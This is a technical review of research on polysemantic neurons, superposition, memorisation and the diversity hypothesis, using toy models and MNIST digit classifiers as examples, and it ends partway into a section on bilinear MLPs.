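Theories of superposition start from a list of features, which nobody has for handwritten digits. Researchers who design a synthetic task can choose the features themselves. If the input consists of 512 independently drawn numbers, those numbers are the features, and a neuron that responds to several of them is polysemantic. Scherlis and colleagues note that researchers can be confident of this because the numbers are independent. The neuron can't be detecting a hidden resemblance between them, like the curve that the digits 3, 5 and 8 share. Researchers can then measure how changing one thing about the network affects the number of polysemantic neurons.

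### Equal losses, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used 512 features. Each was absent from 63 inputs in 64 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix P compressed the features f into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover all 512:

x = Pf

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

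y = L₂h

The loss was the squared difference between f and y. The layer h can have any number of neurons, k, without changing the task.

To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, the team switched on one feature at a time at strength 1. Writing h_i(F_j) for neuron i's activation when only feature j is present, the score is

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / Σ_j h_i(F_j)

A neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.1 for each of five others scores 1/1.5, or 0.67. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999. This threshold is very strict, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1.

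They first gave the network 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The final loss was the same at every learning rate, but low rates left many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold.

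If this also happens with digits, two classifiers with the same accuracy could differ greatly in readability because of an unreported training setting. Informal comparisons between an MNIST network and InceptionV1 do not control for that setting.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference from overlapping features, while the polysemantic ones mostly had positive biases. The team therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active and the network could not learn, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to switch on. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate and had a similar loss.

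On a harder task, where the network had to output the absolute difference between two sets of features, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. But producing them reliably required either slower bias decay or a higher learning rate, in addition to negative starting biases.

Even the cleanest networks kept some neurons that responded to most features. Networks with 32, 64 and 128 input numbers had 33, 65 and 130 of these neurons, respectively. Their positive biases keep them switched on for most inputs, so the ReLU has little effect and they behave linearly. Jermyn and colleagues found that together these neurons compute a rough linear estimate of all the features, which takes about as many neurons as there are input numbers.

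### More neurons per layer

Jermyn and colleagues then varied k from 16 upwards. The loss fell until there were about as many neurons as features, then levelled off. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after that point, even in the largest networks.

The fraction of neurons that were monosemantic, by contrast, peaked at one neuron per feature and fell in wider layers, although the team suspects that longer training would have raised it. A particular feature is more likely to have a clean neuron somewhere in a wider network, which helps someone trying to trace that feature, but a neuron picked at random there is less likely to be readable. Olah doesn't specify which of these cases he had in mind in his ranking.

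The comparison between starting biases also supports the idea that polysemantic neurons help when neurons are scarce. Among networks with at least 256 neurons, those that started with negative biases were more monosemantic. Their losses were slightly higher with 256 to 512 neurons and lower with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons, which fits the capacity rule of Scherlis and colleagues.

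Getting clean neurons takes more computation, since each extra neuron adds 577 parameters to this network. Going from 512 neurons to 1,024 doubles the computation and barely improves the loss. The team tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that an ordinary layer did better with the same computation. The extra computation hardly matters for digit classifiers, because an MLP with 3,000 hidden units has about 2.4 million parameters, fewer than InceptionV1.

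Making the features more frequent reduced the number of monosemantic neurons, starting at about 16 features per input on average and leaving almost none at 128. Elhage and colleagues found the reverse in their model with a ReLU in the hidden layer, where frequent features had their own neurons. The two results are compatible because Elhage's network received each feature separately, while Jermyn's received only 64 numbers, and no network can recover 128 independent values from 64 numbers. Adding neurons after the compression does not restore the lost information, so a digit classifier with a wide second layer after a first layer of 16 neurons would have the same problem.

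### Dropping features or sharing neurons

A network with fewer neurons than features can either leave some features out or share neurons among them, and the loss function affects which it does. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a 50-neuron network to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, about two of which were present at a time. With squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped represent 10 to 12 features. The other exponents they tried above 2, starting at 2.5, also spread the error evenly across features.

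A small calculation shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.13 in the second, so dropping a feature is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so sharing is better.

Digit classifiers usually minimise a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A network that ignored barred 7s entirely might have a high loss on them, so this loss function could favour sharing, but the experiment did not include it.

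An earlier version of the same task shows that synthetic experiments can mislead even when the features are known. Under squared error, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 functions, because the loss was lower than computing 50 of them perfectly would give. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to the experiment's design, which unintentionally mixed the inputs together in the targets. The advantage vanished when they removed the mixing.

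### Two features on one neuron by chance

Polysemantic neurons can also appear when there are plenty of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report posted on the forum LessWrong, trained a network to copy n features through m neurons, where m was at least n. Each training input contained exactly one feature. If W_i is the list of weights that connect feature i to the m neurons, the loss is

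L = Σ_i [(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ‖W_i‖₁]

The first term is zero when the network reproduces feature i at full strength. The second penalises output for feature j when only feature i is present. The third penalises activations, so the loss is lower when fewer neurons represent a feature.

The weights start out random. Up to a constant factor, the first term pushes a weight away from zero with a force of (1 − ‖W_i‖²)|W_ik|, while the penalty pulls it towards zero with a constant force of λ. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. Suppose λ is 0.01 and feature i has four remaining weights of about 0.5. The forces balance when 1 − ‖W_i‖² is about 0.02, so the threshold is 0.5. A weight of 0.52 then grows and one of 0.48 shrinks. Small differences widen in this way until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that had the largest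 weight at the start.

By symmetry, each of the m neurons is equally likely to have the largest starting weight for a given feature, so the same neuron has the largest weight for two features with probability 1/m. The n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m).

What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights. If they are the same, each feature makes the network report the other one as well, and the second term of the loss drives at least one of them off the neuron. If they are opposite, W_i · W_j is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and there is no error to correct. Signs are opposite half the time, so the expected number of neurons that end up with two features is

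n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m)

This kind of neuron computes f₁ − f₂, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one number. That scheme failed when both features were present, which never happens here.

Lecomte and colleagues tested the formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed n²/m, and the constant of one quarter was fairly accurate. For three of these widths, the formula predicts:

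| Neurons | Neurons with two features | Share of neurons | Share of features affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |

The derivation is rough when m is close to n because it counts pairs of features, so a neuron picked by three features can count twice. The probability that a neuron is picked by at least one feature of each sign is 1 − 2(1 − 1/(2m))ⁿ + (1 − 1/m)ⁿ. For 256 features and 256 neurons, this gives about 40 shared neurons at the start of training instead of 64. Features that lose a same-sign collision have to move to another neuron, where they may meet a feature of the opposite sign, which could make up the difference. With 1,024 neurons, the two counts are close, at 14 and 16.

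Lecomte and colleagues stress that widening a layer is an inefficient way to stop features from sharing neurons, because collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. This is true if the aim is to remove every shared neuron, but the fraction of neurons that are shared falls with the square of the width. In a layer with four times as many neurons as features, almost no neurons would be shared.

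They suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy ends up with one feature. This would take less compute, but they had not tested it. Jermyn's results make it plausible that a small change during training is enough.

One difference between this setup and a digit classifier is that the setup assumes features rarely coincide. A reader commenting on the post predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features often occurred together. An author replied that this was worth testing but thought the assumption fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide. For digits, the assumption is realistic if the features are templates, but not if they are strokes, which often appear together.

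The hidden layer also has no ReLU, so a neuron can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative ones. A hidden unit in an ordinary digit classifier is never negative, so it can't separate two templates by sign. Two templates could still share a unit if other neurons distinguished them, and the post proposes a variant like this. The formula would probably still contain 1/m, but there is no reason to expect the same factor of one quarter.

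Few digit classifiers penalize activations, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of this work, reports that noise in the neurons also leads to incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues say the theory covers only simplified settings, though they also observed the effect in trained models. They add that a neuron's responses alone cannot show whether it is polysemantic by chance or because the layer had too few neurons.

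### Mixed neurons that training has no reason to remove

The quadrant networks in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, by Michael Bleher, are small enough to examine the effects of chance and of having too few neurons one neuron at a time. In one hand-built network, the three first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x + y), ReLU(−x + y) and ReLU(−x − y). None of them responds when x is positive and y is equally negative, so the next layer has to identify the fourth quadrant from all three being inactive. This works only near the line x + y = 0, and the network classifies 86.6% of 1,000 test points correctly. The hand-built version with four clean neurons classifies all of them correctly.

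The trained networks did not match either design. The one with four first-layer neurons reached 99.7% accuracy and the one with three reached 99.9%, a difference of two data points out of 1,000. Two of the four neurons mixed both coordinates, compared with one of the three, so the narrower network did not mix more. The hand-built three-neuron design mixes the coordinates in every neuron, but the trained network shows that this is not necessary with only three neurons.

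It is unclear whether training made these neurons cleaner than chance would. If a neuron counts as clean when its weights point within 15 degrees of an axis, a random direction in the plane is clean one time in three. Four random neurons would include at least two clean ones about 41% of the time, and three random neurons would do so about 26% of the time. Any network that separates the quadrants well has a low loss, so training may have left some of the original mixing in place.

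Bleher also points out that the labels depend on the choice of features. If the features were x + y and x − y instead of x and y, a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the clean and mixed labels would swap. On a synthetic task the researcher knows which features generated the data, but a different set may work just as well for the network. The paper's experiments use no image data and leave natural data for later work, so they offer no direct evidence about digits.

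Another synthetic task shows more clearly that mixing can grow with width. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a network that has to compute the logical AND of every pair of its inputs, where inputs and outputs both have clean meanings. As the layer gets wider, the trained network spreads each computation over as many neurons as possible, which reduces its errors. The extra neurons help by contributing to every output, rather than by separating features that had shared neurons. The opposite happened in Jermyn's networks, so whether width makes neurons more monosemantic depends on the task.

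### Redundancy under dropout

Dropout also encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) compares a layer with dropout to a noisy communication line. If each layer switches off a fraction D of its neurons and nothing is stored redundantly, the information left after N layers is proportional to (1 − D)^N. With an error-correcting code, it can stay at 1 − D. For five layers with 20% dropout, this means 33% is left without the code, while 80% can be left with it.

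In their main experiments, they trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 photographs with different dropout rates and measured how much each layer's activations varied along each main direction. A redundant layer has most of its variation in a few directions, because many neurons carry the same information. Higher dropout rates generally concentrated more of the variation in a few directions, as the theory predicts.

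The experiment has no known features, so it measures redundancy and not the number of meanings per neuron. A layer can be redundant without being polysemantic. With three neurons for each feature, it could give every feature three identical, monosemantic copies, and at 20% dropout it would lose all three copies of a given feature only 0.8% of the time. Overlapping groups of neurons can protect more features with the same number of neurons, but the neurons shared between groups would be polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues found fewer effective features under dropout, which fits either arrangement.

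### Widening a digit classifier

Widening a digit classifier's hidden layer from 30 neurons to 3,000, with nothing else changed, should mostly eliminate the sharing of neurons between features that is caused by a shortage of neurons, provided the number of features stays the same. In Jermyn's task, that number is fixed at 512. A digit classifier could use the extra neurons to add templates for rarer ways of writing each digit. The number of features per neuron would then fall more slowly than the increase in width suggests. Bereska and colleagues' measurements on MNIST networks of different widths don't show whether this happens, because they leave out each network's starting number of effective features.

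Chance collisions would become rare in wider networks but would not disappear. If the classifier had 300 features and Lecomte's formula applied, about 75 of 300 neurons would be shared, or one in four. In a network with 3,000 neurons, seven or eight would be shared, or one in 400.

The band of nearly linear neurons in Jermyn's networks suggests another effect of width, which nobody seems to have tested on digits. Ten neurons that are always on can carry any linear function from the pixels to the ten class scores. A linear classifier already gets about 92% of MNIST right, so training is likely to produce such a function. The signals in these neurons can be mixed together without changing the network's output, so there is little pressure for each neuron to represent a single feature. Ten such neurons would take up most of a 16-neuron layer but only 2% of a 512-neuron layer. Narrow digit classifiers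 could therefore have mostly unreadable neurons even if no features were in superposition. One could test this by looking for neurons that are active on nearly every image.

Mixing that does not raise the loss would persist in a wider layer, since adding neurons creates no training pressure to remove it. If the task favours spreading each computation over the whole layer, as the AND task does, a wider layer would have more mixed neurons. Dropout would still favour redundancy at any width, although a wide layer has room to provide it through duplicate neurons that are not mixed. An experiment on digits would need to vary the learning rate and starting biases along with the number of neurons, because both changed Jermyn's networks so much at a fixed width.

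## Memorised examples and the variety of the training data

The experiments on synthetic tasks changed the network or its training while the features stayed the same. Two of Olah's explanations for his ranking concern the training data instead. The first is that digit classifiers overfit, learning details of particular training images that don't help with new ones. The second is that these details are so rare that a network can pack many of them into the same neurons. If either is right, widening the hidden layer might not make a digit classifier readable, because the network would still learn features that no person would think to look for.

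### Toy models that store examples

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied memorisation in the compression model that Elhage and colleagues had used to demonstrate superposition. Henighan's team trained the model on a fixed set of T examples, and varied T, instead of generating new inputs throughout training as Elhage's team had. Each example had 10,000 possible features, and each feature was absent with probability 0.999, so about ten were present. The team scaled every example to the same length and had the model compress it into two numbers, which made the results easy to plot.

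With up to several hundred training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the positions of the examples, h_i = Wx_i, formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. The model represented each example as a feature. From about 5,000 examples, it instead represented five of the real features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern, and the error on new examples was higher than with less data. This rise and later fall in the error is known as double descent.

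The polygon can store examples because two examples rarely share a feature (about one pair in a hundred does). When the model receives one example, the features of its neighbours on the polygon also get some signal. As with templates spaced around a circle, a negative constant can remove this interference, but it leaves less of the correct signal as the number of examples grows, so the weights have to be larger to restore it. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited numerical precision a polygon could store any number of examples that share no features.

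Memorised examples suit superposition better than almost any other feature. Each input is only one training example, so two of these features never occur together. They are also extremely rare, which gives them a high kurtosis. A feature that picks out one image in 60,000 has a kurtosis of about 60,000, and in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, anything above 3 is enough for features to benefit from sharing neurons. Giving each memorised image its own neuron would waste nearly the whole layer. But a neuron that helps to store hundreds of images may respond to a set with no shared stroke or other common feature for a researcher to find.

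Adam Jermyn replicated the three regimes, although his models needed about 20,000 examples to reach the pentagon, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He then tested two possible causes of the switch. The first was how often each feature appeared, and this did matter: models began to learn shared features once the data contained each one roughly ten times. This pattern was less clean in models with more than two hidden dimensions. The second was that models stopped storing examples because the weights would have to be too large. In that case a stronger penalty on large weights should have made the switch happen earlier, but it did not.

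By that standard, MNIST has plenty of data. A style of 7 that only one writer in 500 uses would still appear about 12 times among the roughly 6,000 training 7s. If the rule also held for MNIST, a network trained on it would memorise only the oddest images and learn shared features for the rest.

Jermyn also trained models on large data sets in which one example appeared several times. Learning a feature helps on every input that contains it, while memorising a repeated example helps with all of that example's features each time it appears. By a rough calculation, with N features and R repeats, memorising is better when R exceeds a constant times T/N. The constant was about 0.4 in his larger data sets. In one model trained on 30,000 examples, an example that appeared five times replaced one of the five features. A network might treat a group of near-duplicates in MNIST much like one repeated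 example, and the resulting feature would be hard to distinguish from a template.

The toy model reconstructs its input and has no ReLU in its hidden layer, so it is quite different from a classifier. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student who also replicated the work, found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

### Looking for memorised digits

Olah extended the idea to MNIST in a comment published with the paper. It is hard to study superposition in a real network because nobody knows what its features are. Data points are an exception, because the researcher has a complete list of them. Olah took an MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units and gave each training image a score, its maximal data dimensionality:

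D*_i = sup_v (v · h_i)² / Σ_j (v · h_j)²

Here h_i is the list of hidden activations on image i, and v is a direction in the layer. The fraction is image i's share of the training set's total squared activation along v. The "sup" means that the score uses the direction in which this share is largest. Suppose a layer of two neurons has activations (1, 0) on two images and (0, 1) on a third. The third image scores 1 because only it activates the second neuron, while the first two score 0.5 each because their activations are identical. Choosing v separately for each image matters because a memorised image will probably activate some ordinary features too, and the best direction can avoid them.

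Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorised them as special cases, but he called the evidence far from conclusive.

The score has an exact formula, which makes it easier to see what it measures:

D*_i = h_iᵀ (Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ)⁻¹ h_i

Statisticians call this quantity leverage. It is high when an image's activations are unlike those of the other images, for whatever reason. The scores add up to the number of neurons, provided that no neuron's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. For 512 neurons and 60,000 images, the average is about 0.0085. An image with 100 times the average would score 0.85, which means that along some direction in activation space, it would account for 85% of the sum of the images' squared projections.

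Hobbhahn repeated the MNIST experiment and obtained a similar curve when he sorted the images by score. He then varied the network and its training:

- Networks of different widths gave curves of much the same shape, and the closer two networks were in width, the more similarly they ranked the images.
- Networks that differed only in their random seed ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87.
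- The training images that a network misclassified were spread almost evenly over the whole range of scores. He had expected them at the low end, among images the network had failed to learn.
- Changing the penalty on large weights had almost no effect.
- The curve hardly changed between a randomly initialised network and the fully trained one, and the ranking of the images was very similar too.

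The last result undermines the memorisation reading. An untrained network has memorised nothing, so if it gives nearly the same images high scores, a high score cannot show that a trained network memorised them. More likely, images score highly because they are unusual. A layer of several hundred random ReLU units keeps much of the information about which images resemble one another, so an unusual digit will have unusual activations even before training. The stability of the scores across widths and seeds, which looks like support for the measure, would then also come from the images.

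The score also does not depend on labels. An ordinary 4 mislabelled as a 9 would score low, even though the network could only match that label by memorising the example.

The odd digits may still have been memorised. The next step is to subtract each image's score in the untrained network from its score in the trained one. Hobbhahn found his scores by numerical search, and he warns that an unfinished search gives plausible but wrong curves. The exact formula avoids that problem.

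### How much do digit classifiers memorise?

A more direct approach is to remove an image from the training set and see whether the network still gets it right. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of image i as

mem_i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

Retraining for every image would take far too long, so Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the MNIST training images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that were not. They did the same for two collections of photographs. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Unlike the photograph collections, MNIST had few memorised images, which they attribute to its low variability and large number of examples per class.

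This is awkward for the overfitting explanation, which needs ImageNet networks to overfit less than MNIST ones. By this measure they memorise far more.

A weaker form of the explanation could still hold, because the measure tests whether the network predicts the right label, not which features it uses. A network might recognise an upright 1 by a quirk shared by a few dozen training images, and still classify each of them correctly when that image is left out of training. None of those images would count as memorised, but the neuron that detects the quirk would still be hard to interpret. A low memorisation score therefore rules out a large number of images that the network can only handle as special cases, but not features peculiar to the training set.

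Morcos and colleagues tracked how well an MNIST network trained on correct labels tolerated the removal of neurons as training went on. Its tolerance began to fall when its training and test losses started to diverge, a sign that the network came to depend more heavily on individual neurons as it overfitted.

Researchers can also force a network to memorise by giving it wrong labels. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training images and counted how many neurons they had to remove to change a prediction. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, it took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Each memorised image may therefore depend on only a few neurons. However, the network's predictions for these images may also have been less confident, in which case fewer removals would change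 them, whichever neurons were removed.

They then trained a nine-layer CNN on MNIST so that memorisation would happen in chosen neurons. Some neurons were always active. Each image also had a small set of extra neurons that were active only when that image came up in training. Removing all the extra neurons afterwards had these effects:

| MNIST images | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
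|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | 100% | 0.1% |
| Correctly labelled training images | 100% | 99.2% |
| Test images | 99.0% | 99.3% |

A digit classifier can therefore keep its special cases almost entirely separate from what it uses for ordinary digits. Maini and colleagues measured accuracy, not how easy the neurons were to interpret, but their method would test the data explanation well. If neurons are hard to interpret because of memorised images, the neurons that were always active should be easier to interpret than those of a normal network.

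Without such a method, memorised and shared features seem to coexist. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on shuffled labels hold information in their hidden layers that would give much better predictions of the true labels. An MLP trained by Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, shows something similar in its outputs. When they replaced every MNIST training label with a wrong one, the network's accuracy on test images fell to 0.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. The network must be able to recognise the true digit to avoid it that consistently.

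There is little evidence that neurons in ordinary classifiers each memorise one image. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) scored neurons by their sensitivity to particular training images, using CIFAR-10 and other collections of colour images. Many neurons were highly sensitive to single images in networks trained without labels, but neurons in networks trained with labels were sensitive to whole classes. This is evidence against neurons dedicated to single memorised images, but weaker evidence against images stored in superposition, because a neuron that helps to store hundreds of images need not be especially sensitive to any one of them.

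The best sign that memorising and superposition go together in a trained network comes from an MLP that Bereska and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 53. The network first memorised the sums it was shown, then abruptly began to get unseen sums right. Their count of effective features fell sharply at that moment, although the network's width and training data had not changed. This fits Nanda's observation that small modular addition networks can be very clean. However, fewer effective features do not guarantee readable neurons, and a digit classifier has no exact rule to learn.

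### The diversity hypothesis

Even a network that memorises nothing may not learn features that people recognise. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually learns interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if its training data vary enough at that level, and usually fails to if they do not. They reason that people can only interpret fairly general features, and that training does not favour general features when narrow ones are enough for the task. They don't expect diversity always to be enough, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

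The idea came from a CNN that learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. A program generates each level with a random layout of objects. The readable features the team found also corresponded to objects. They were in the third of five convolutional layers and detected coins, enemies and obstacles. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of coloured pixels. Later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

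To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained the same architecture on between 100 and 100,000 levels, twice for each number. Two researchers separately judged whether eight features in each network consistently picked out the same objects, and whether each feature's effect on the predicted chance of success made sense. They weren't told how many levels the network had trained on. For each number of levels, the table gives the average over the two networks, with the range of the four judgements in brackets.

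| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% (70–96%) |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so the difference did not show in training performance. All the networks also had the same number of neurons. This is the clearest case, among the evidence on Olah's ranking, of readability changing when only the data changes.

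The judgements were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could sometimes guess the number of levels from other clues, and that they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". The trend is large enough to show despite a good deal of noise, but interpretability did not always improve with generalisation. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the networks got better at new levels, but their features got no easier to interpret.

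The hypothesis might apply to MNIST because its 60,000 images are all pale strokes on a dark background, scaled to one size and centred. The hole in a 0 is nearly always in the same place, so a network can detect it with a few weights on the central pixels, whereas finding a loop anywhere in a picture requires something like a loop detector. Photographs of a thousand kinds of object allow far fewer such shortcuts.

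But the hypothesis comes with no measure of diversity, so it can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. When feature visualisation produced only clouds of colour for most of their network, Hilton's team tried to make the game more varied by generating random artwork for its objects and adding noise to the images. The visualisations did not improve. The team suggested that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires, which makes it even harder to say in advance whether a data set has enough. The data also cannot fully explain Olah's ranking, which places large CNNs for MNIST slightly above an MLP trained on the same digits.

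Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis on digit classifiers. In the closest result, training on noisy images gave one type of digit classifier clearer patterns in its weights, but adding noise is quite different from adding a wider range of handwriting. A proper test would need few resources. One could train copies of the same MLP on 600, 6,000 and 60,000 digits, and another on 60,000 digits that had been shifted, rotated and resized at random, then ask people to judge the neurons without knowing which network they came from. Comparing the last two networks would show the effect of variety when the number of images stays the same.

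*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on text. It keeps a small language model's settings fixed and separately varies the number of training examples (from 200 to 200,000), the size of the vocabulary, the number of rules to learn, and how reliably a word's identity reveals its role. It concludes that diversity drives the emergence of mechanisms that work with abstract roles instead of particular words. The experiment detects these mechanisms by intervening on the model, so the results don't depend on opinions about what looks readable. The equivalent for digits would be to erase or add a stroke and check whether a neuron responds the same way wherever the stroke appears.

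## Digit classifiers whose function was recovered

Researchers may be able to work out what a network computes even if its neurons are hard to interpret. They have done this for two kinds of small network trained on MNIST images, a CNN that learned an unusual labelling rule and a type of MLP whose weights can be analysed with ordinary linear algebra.

### A CNN with a secret rule

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, released a small CNN and challenged people to find out what it did. He had invented a rule that puts about half of all MNIST images in class 1 and the rest in class 0, and had trained the network on those labels. The network labelled 95.58% of test images correctly. Contestants had the network and the images, but not the labels. Casper told them that one sentence could describe the rule, and gave them an image of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

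Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, criticises researchers for picking networks and tasks that suit their methods, which contestants could not do here. His rule compares an image x with the image in the hint, t, by adding up the differences between their pixels:

d = Σ_j |x_j − t_j|

Images with a small or large d belong to class 1, and those in between belong to class 0.

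Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on the challenge at a hackathon and describe their solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*. They started with the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two class scores, so only the difference between a neuron's two outgoing weights matters.

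They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Two directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, so they could plot each image as a point in two dimensions while losing little information. The points formed a V, with the images that the network put in class 0 near the corner and those it put in class 1 along the two arms.

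Feature visualisation of the arms' directions gave no clear picture. Visualising all 200 neurons worked better, and most of the clear pictures showed either a 1 or the negative of a 1. The neurons that showed a 1 were active along one arm, and those that showed its negative were active along the other. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added the hint image to the chart, it was the furthest point on the first arm. The furthest image on the second arm was a 0, which did not help them, but the negative of the hint image, 1 − t, matched that arm's direction.

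After some trial and error, they arrived at the score

s = Σ_j x_j (t_j − 0.5)

with the pixels of x running from 0 to 255 and those of t from 0 to 1. Their rule puts an image in class 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and in class 1 otherwise. It agrees with the network on 96.2% of images. Even Casper's own rule might not do much better, since the network gets 4.4% of test images wrong.

The two rules are nearly the same, and differ only because some of the target's pixels are grey. If x also runs from 0 to 1 and each target pixel is either 0 or 1, then |x_j − t_j| equals t_j + x_j − 2x_j t_j. Summing over the pixels gives d = Σ_j t_j − 2s, so the distance d falls as s rises.

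This makes the task much simpler than telling ten digits apart. It needs one weighted sum of the pixels and two thresholds, a and b, which two neurons could provide:

ReLU(s − b) + ReLU(a − s)

This is zero when s is between a and b, and positive otherwise. Casper's network used 79 neurons to do the same thing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn counted 48 that detect the 1 and 31 that detect its negative, and found that the other 121 neurons do nothing useful. Two features are spread over dozens of neurons, which is almost the reverse of superposition.

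### Testing the explanation

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set each group of detectors to zero. Zeroing the detectors for the negative moved nearly every image into class 1. These neurons contribute negatively when they detect nothing, so zero is not a neutral value for them.

Setting each neuron to its minimum over the data set worked better. On images closer to the negative, removing the detectors for the negative reduced performance to chance (50%), while removing the detectors for the 1 had almost no effect. The opposite happened on images closer to the 1. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to zero in their CIFAR-10 network did less damage than setting them to their mean, so the best ablation value seems to vary between networks.

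The strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other images wherever the explanation implies that this should not matter. For example, if an image should not activate the detectors for the 1, they receive values from another image that should not activate them. If it should, they receive values from an image with a similar s. The 121 useless neurons receive values from any image. With all these replacements at once, the network kept 93% to 94% of its original labels, so about 6% of its behaviour depends on something the explanation leaves out.

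The explanation also starts at the last hidden layer, so it describes what those neurons detect but not how the earlier convolutional filters produce a detector for the digit 1.

The hint helped too. Casper regrets giving it, because one person used it to find the rule just by playing with the model. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. Their visualisations support this, since they already showed 1s and negatives of 1s, but finding the exact target would have been harder.

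The CNN learned from ordinary MNIST images, and its neurons were still fairly easy to interpret, so a lack of variety in the images does not by itself make neurons unreadable. The labels also matter, which fits the suggestion by Hilton's team that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires.

Casper's second challenge used a small transformer that sorts pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked, but argued that recovering the labelling rule from it would not be feasible. Casper thought the network had learned to interpolate between nearby examples rather than follow a compact algorithm. An ordinary digit classifier could be similar, in which case a researcher might be able to list its templates without finding a short rule behind them.

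### Bilinear layers

An ordinary MLP is hard to read partly because its ReLUs make the effective picture for each digit depend on the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this by replacing the ReLU layer with a bilinear one:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Each hidden unit therefore computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, (w_a · x)(v_a · x). The score for a digit is a weighted sum of these products. If u_a is the weight that connects unit a to the digit, then

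z = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_a u_a w_a v_aᵀ

Q is the digit's interaction matrix, which has one weight for every pair of inputs. (The digit classifiers also have a linear layer before the bilinear one, but its weights can be multiplied into W and V.)

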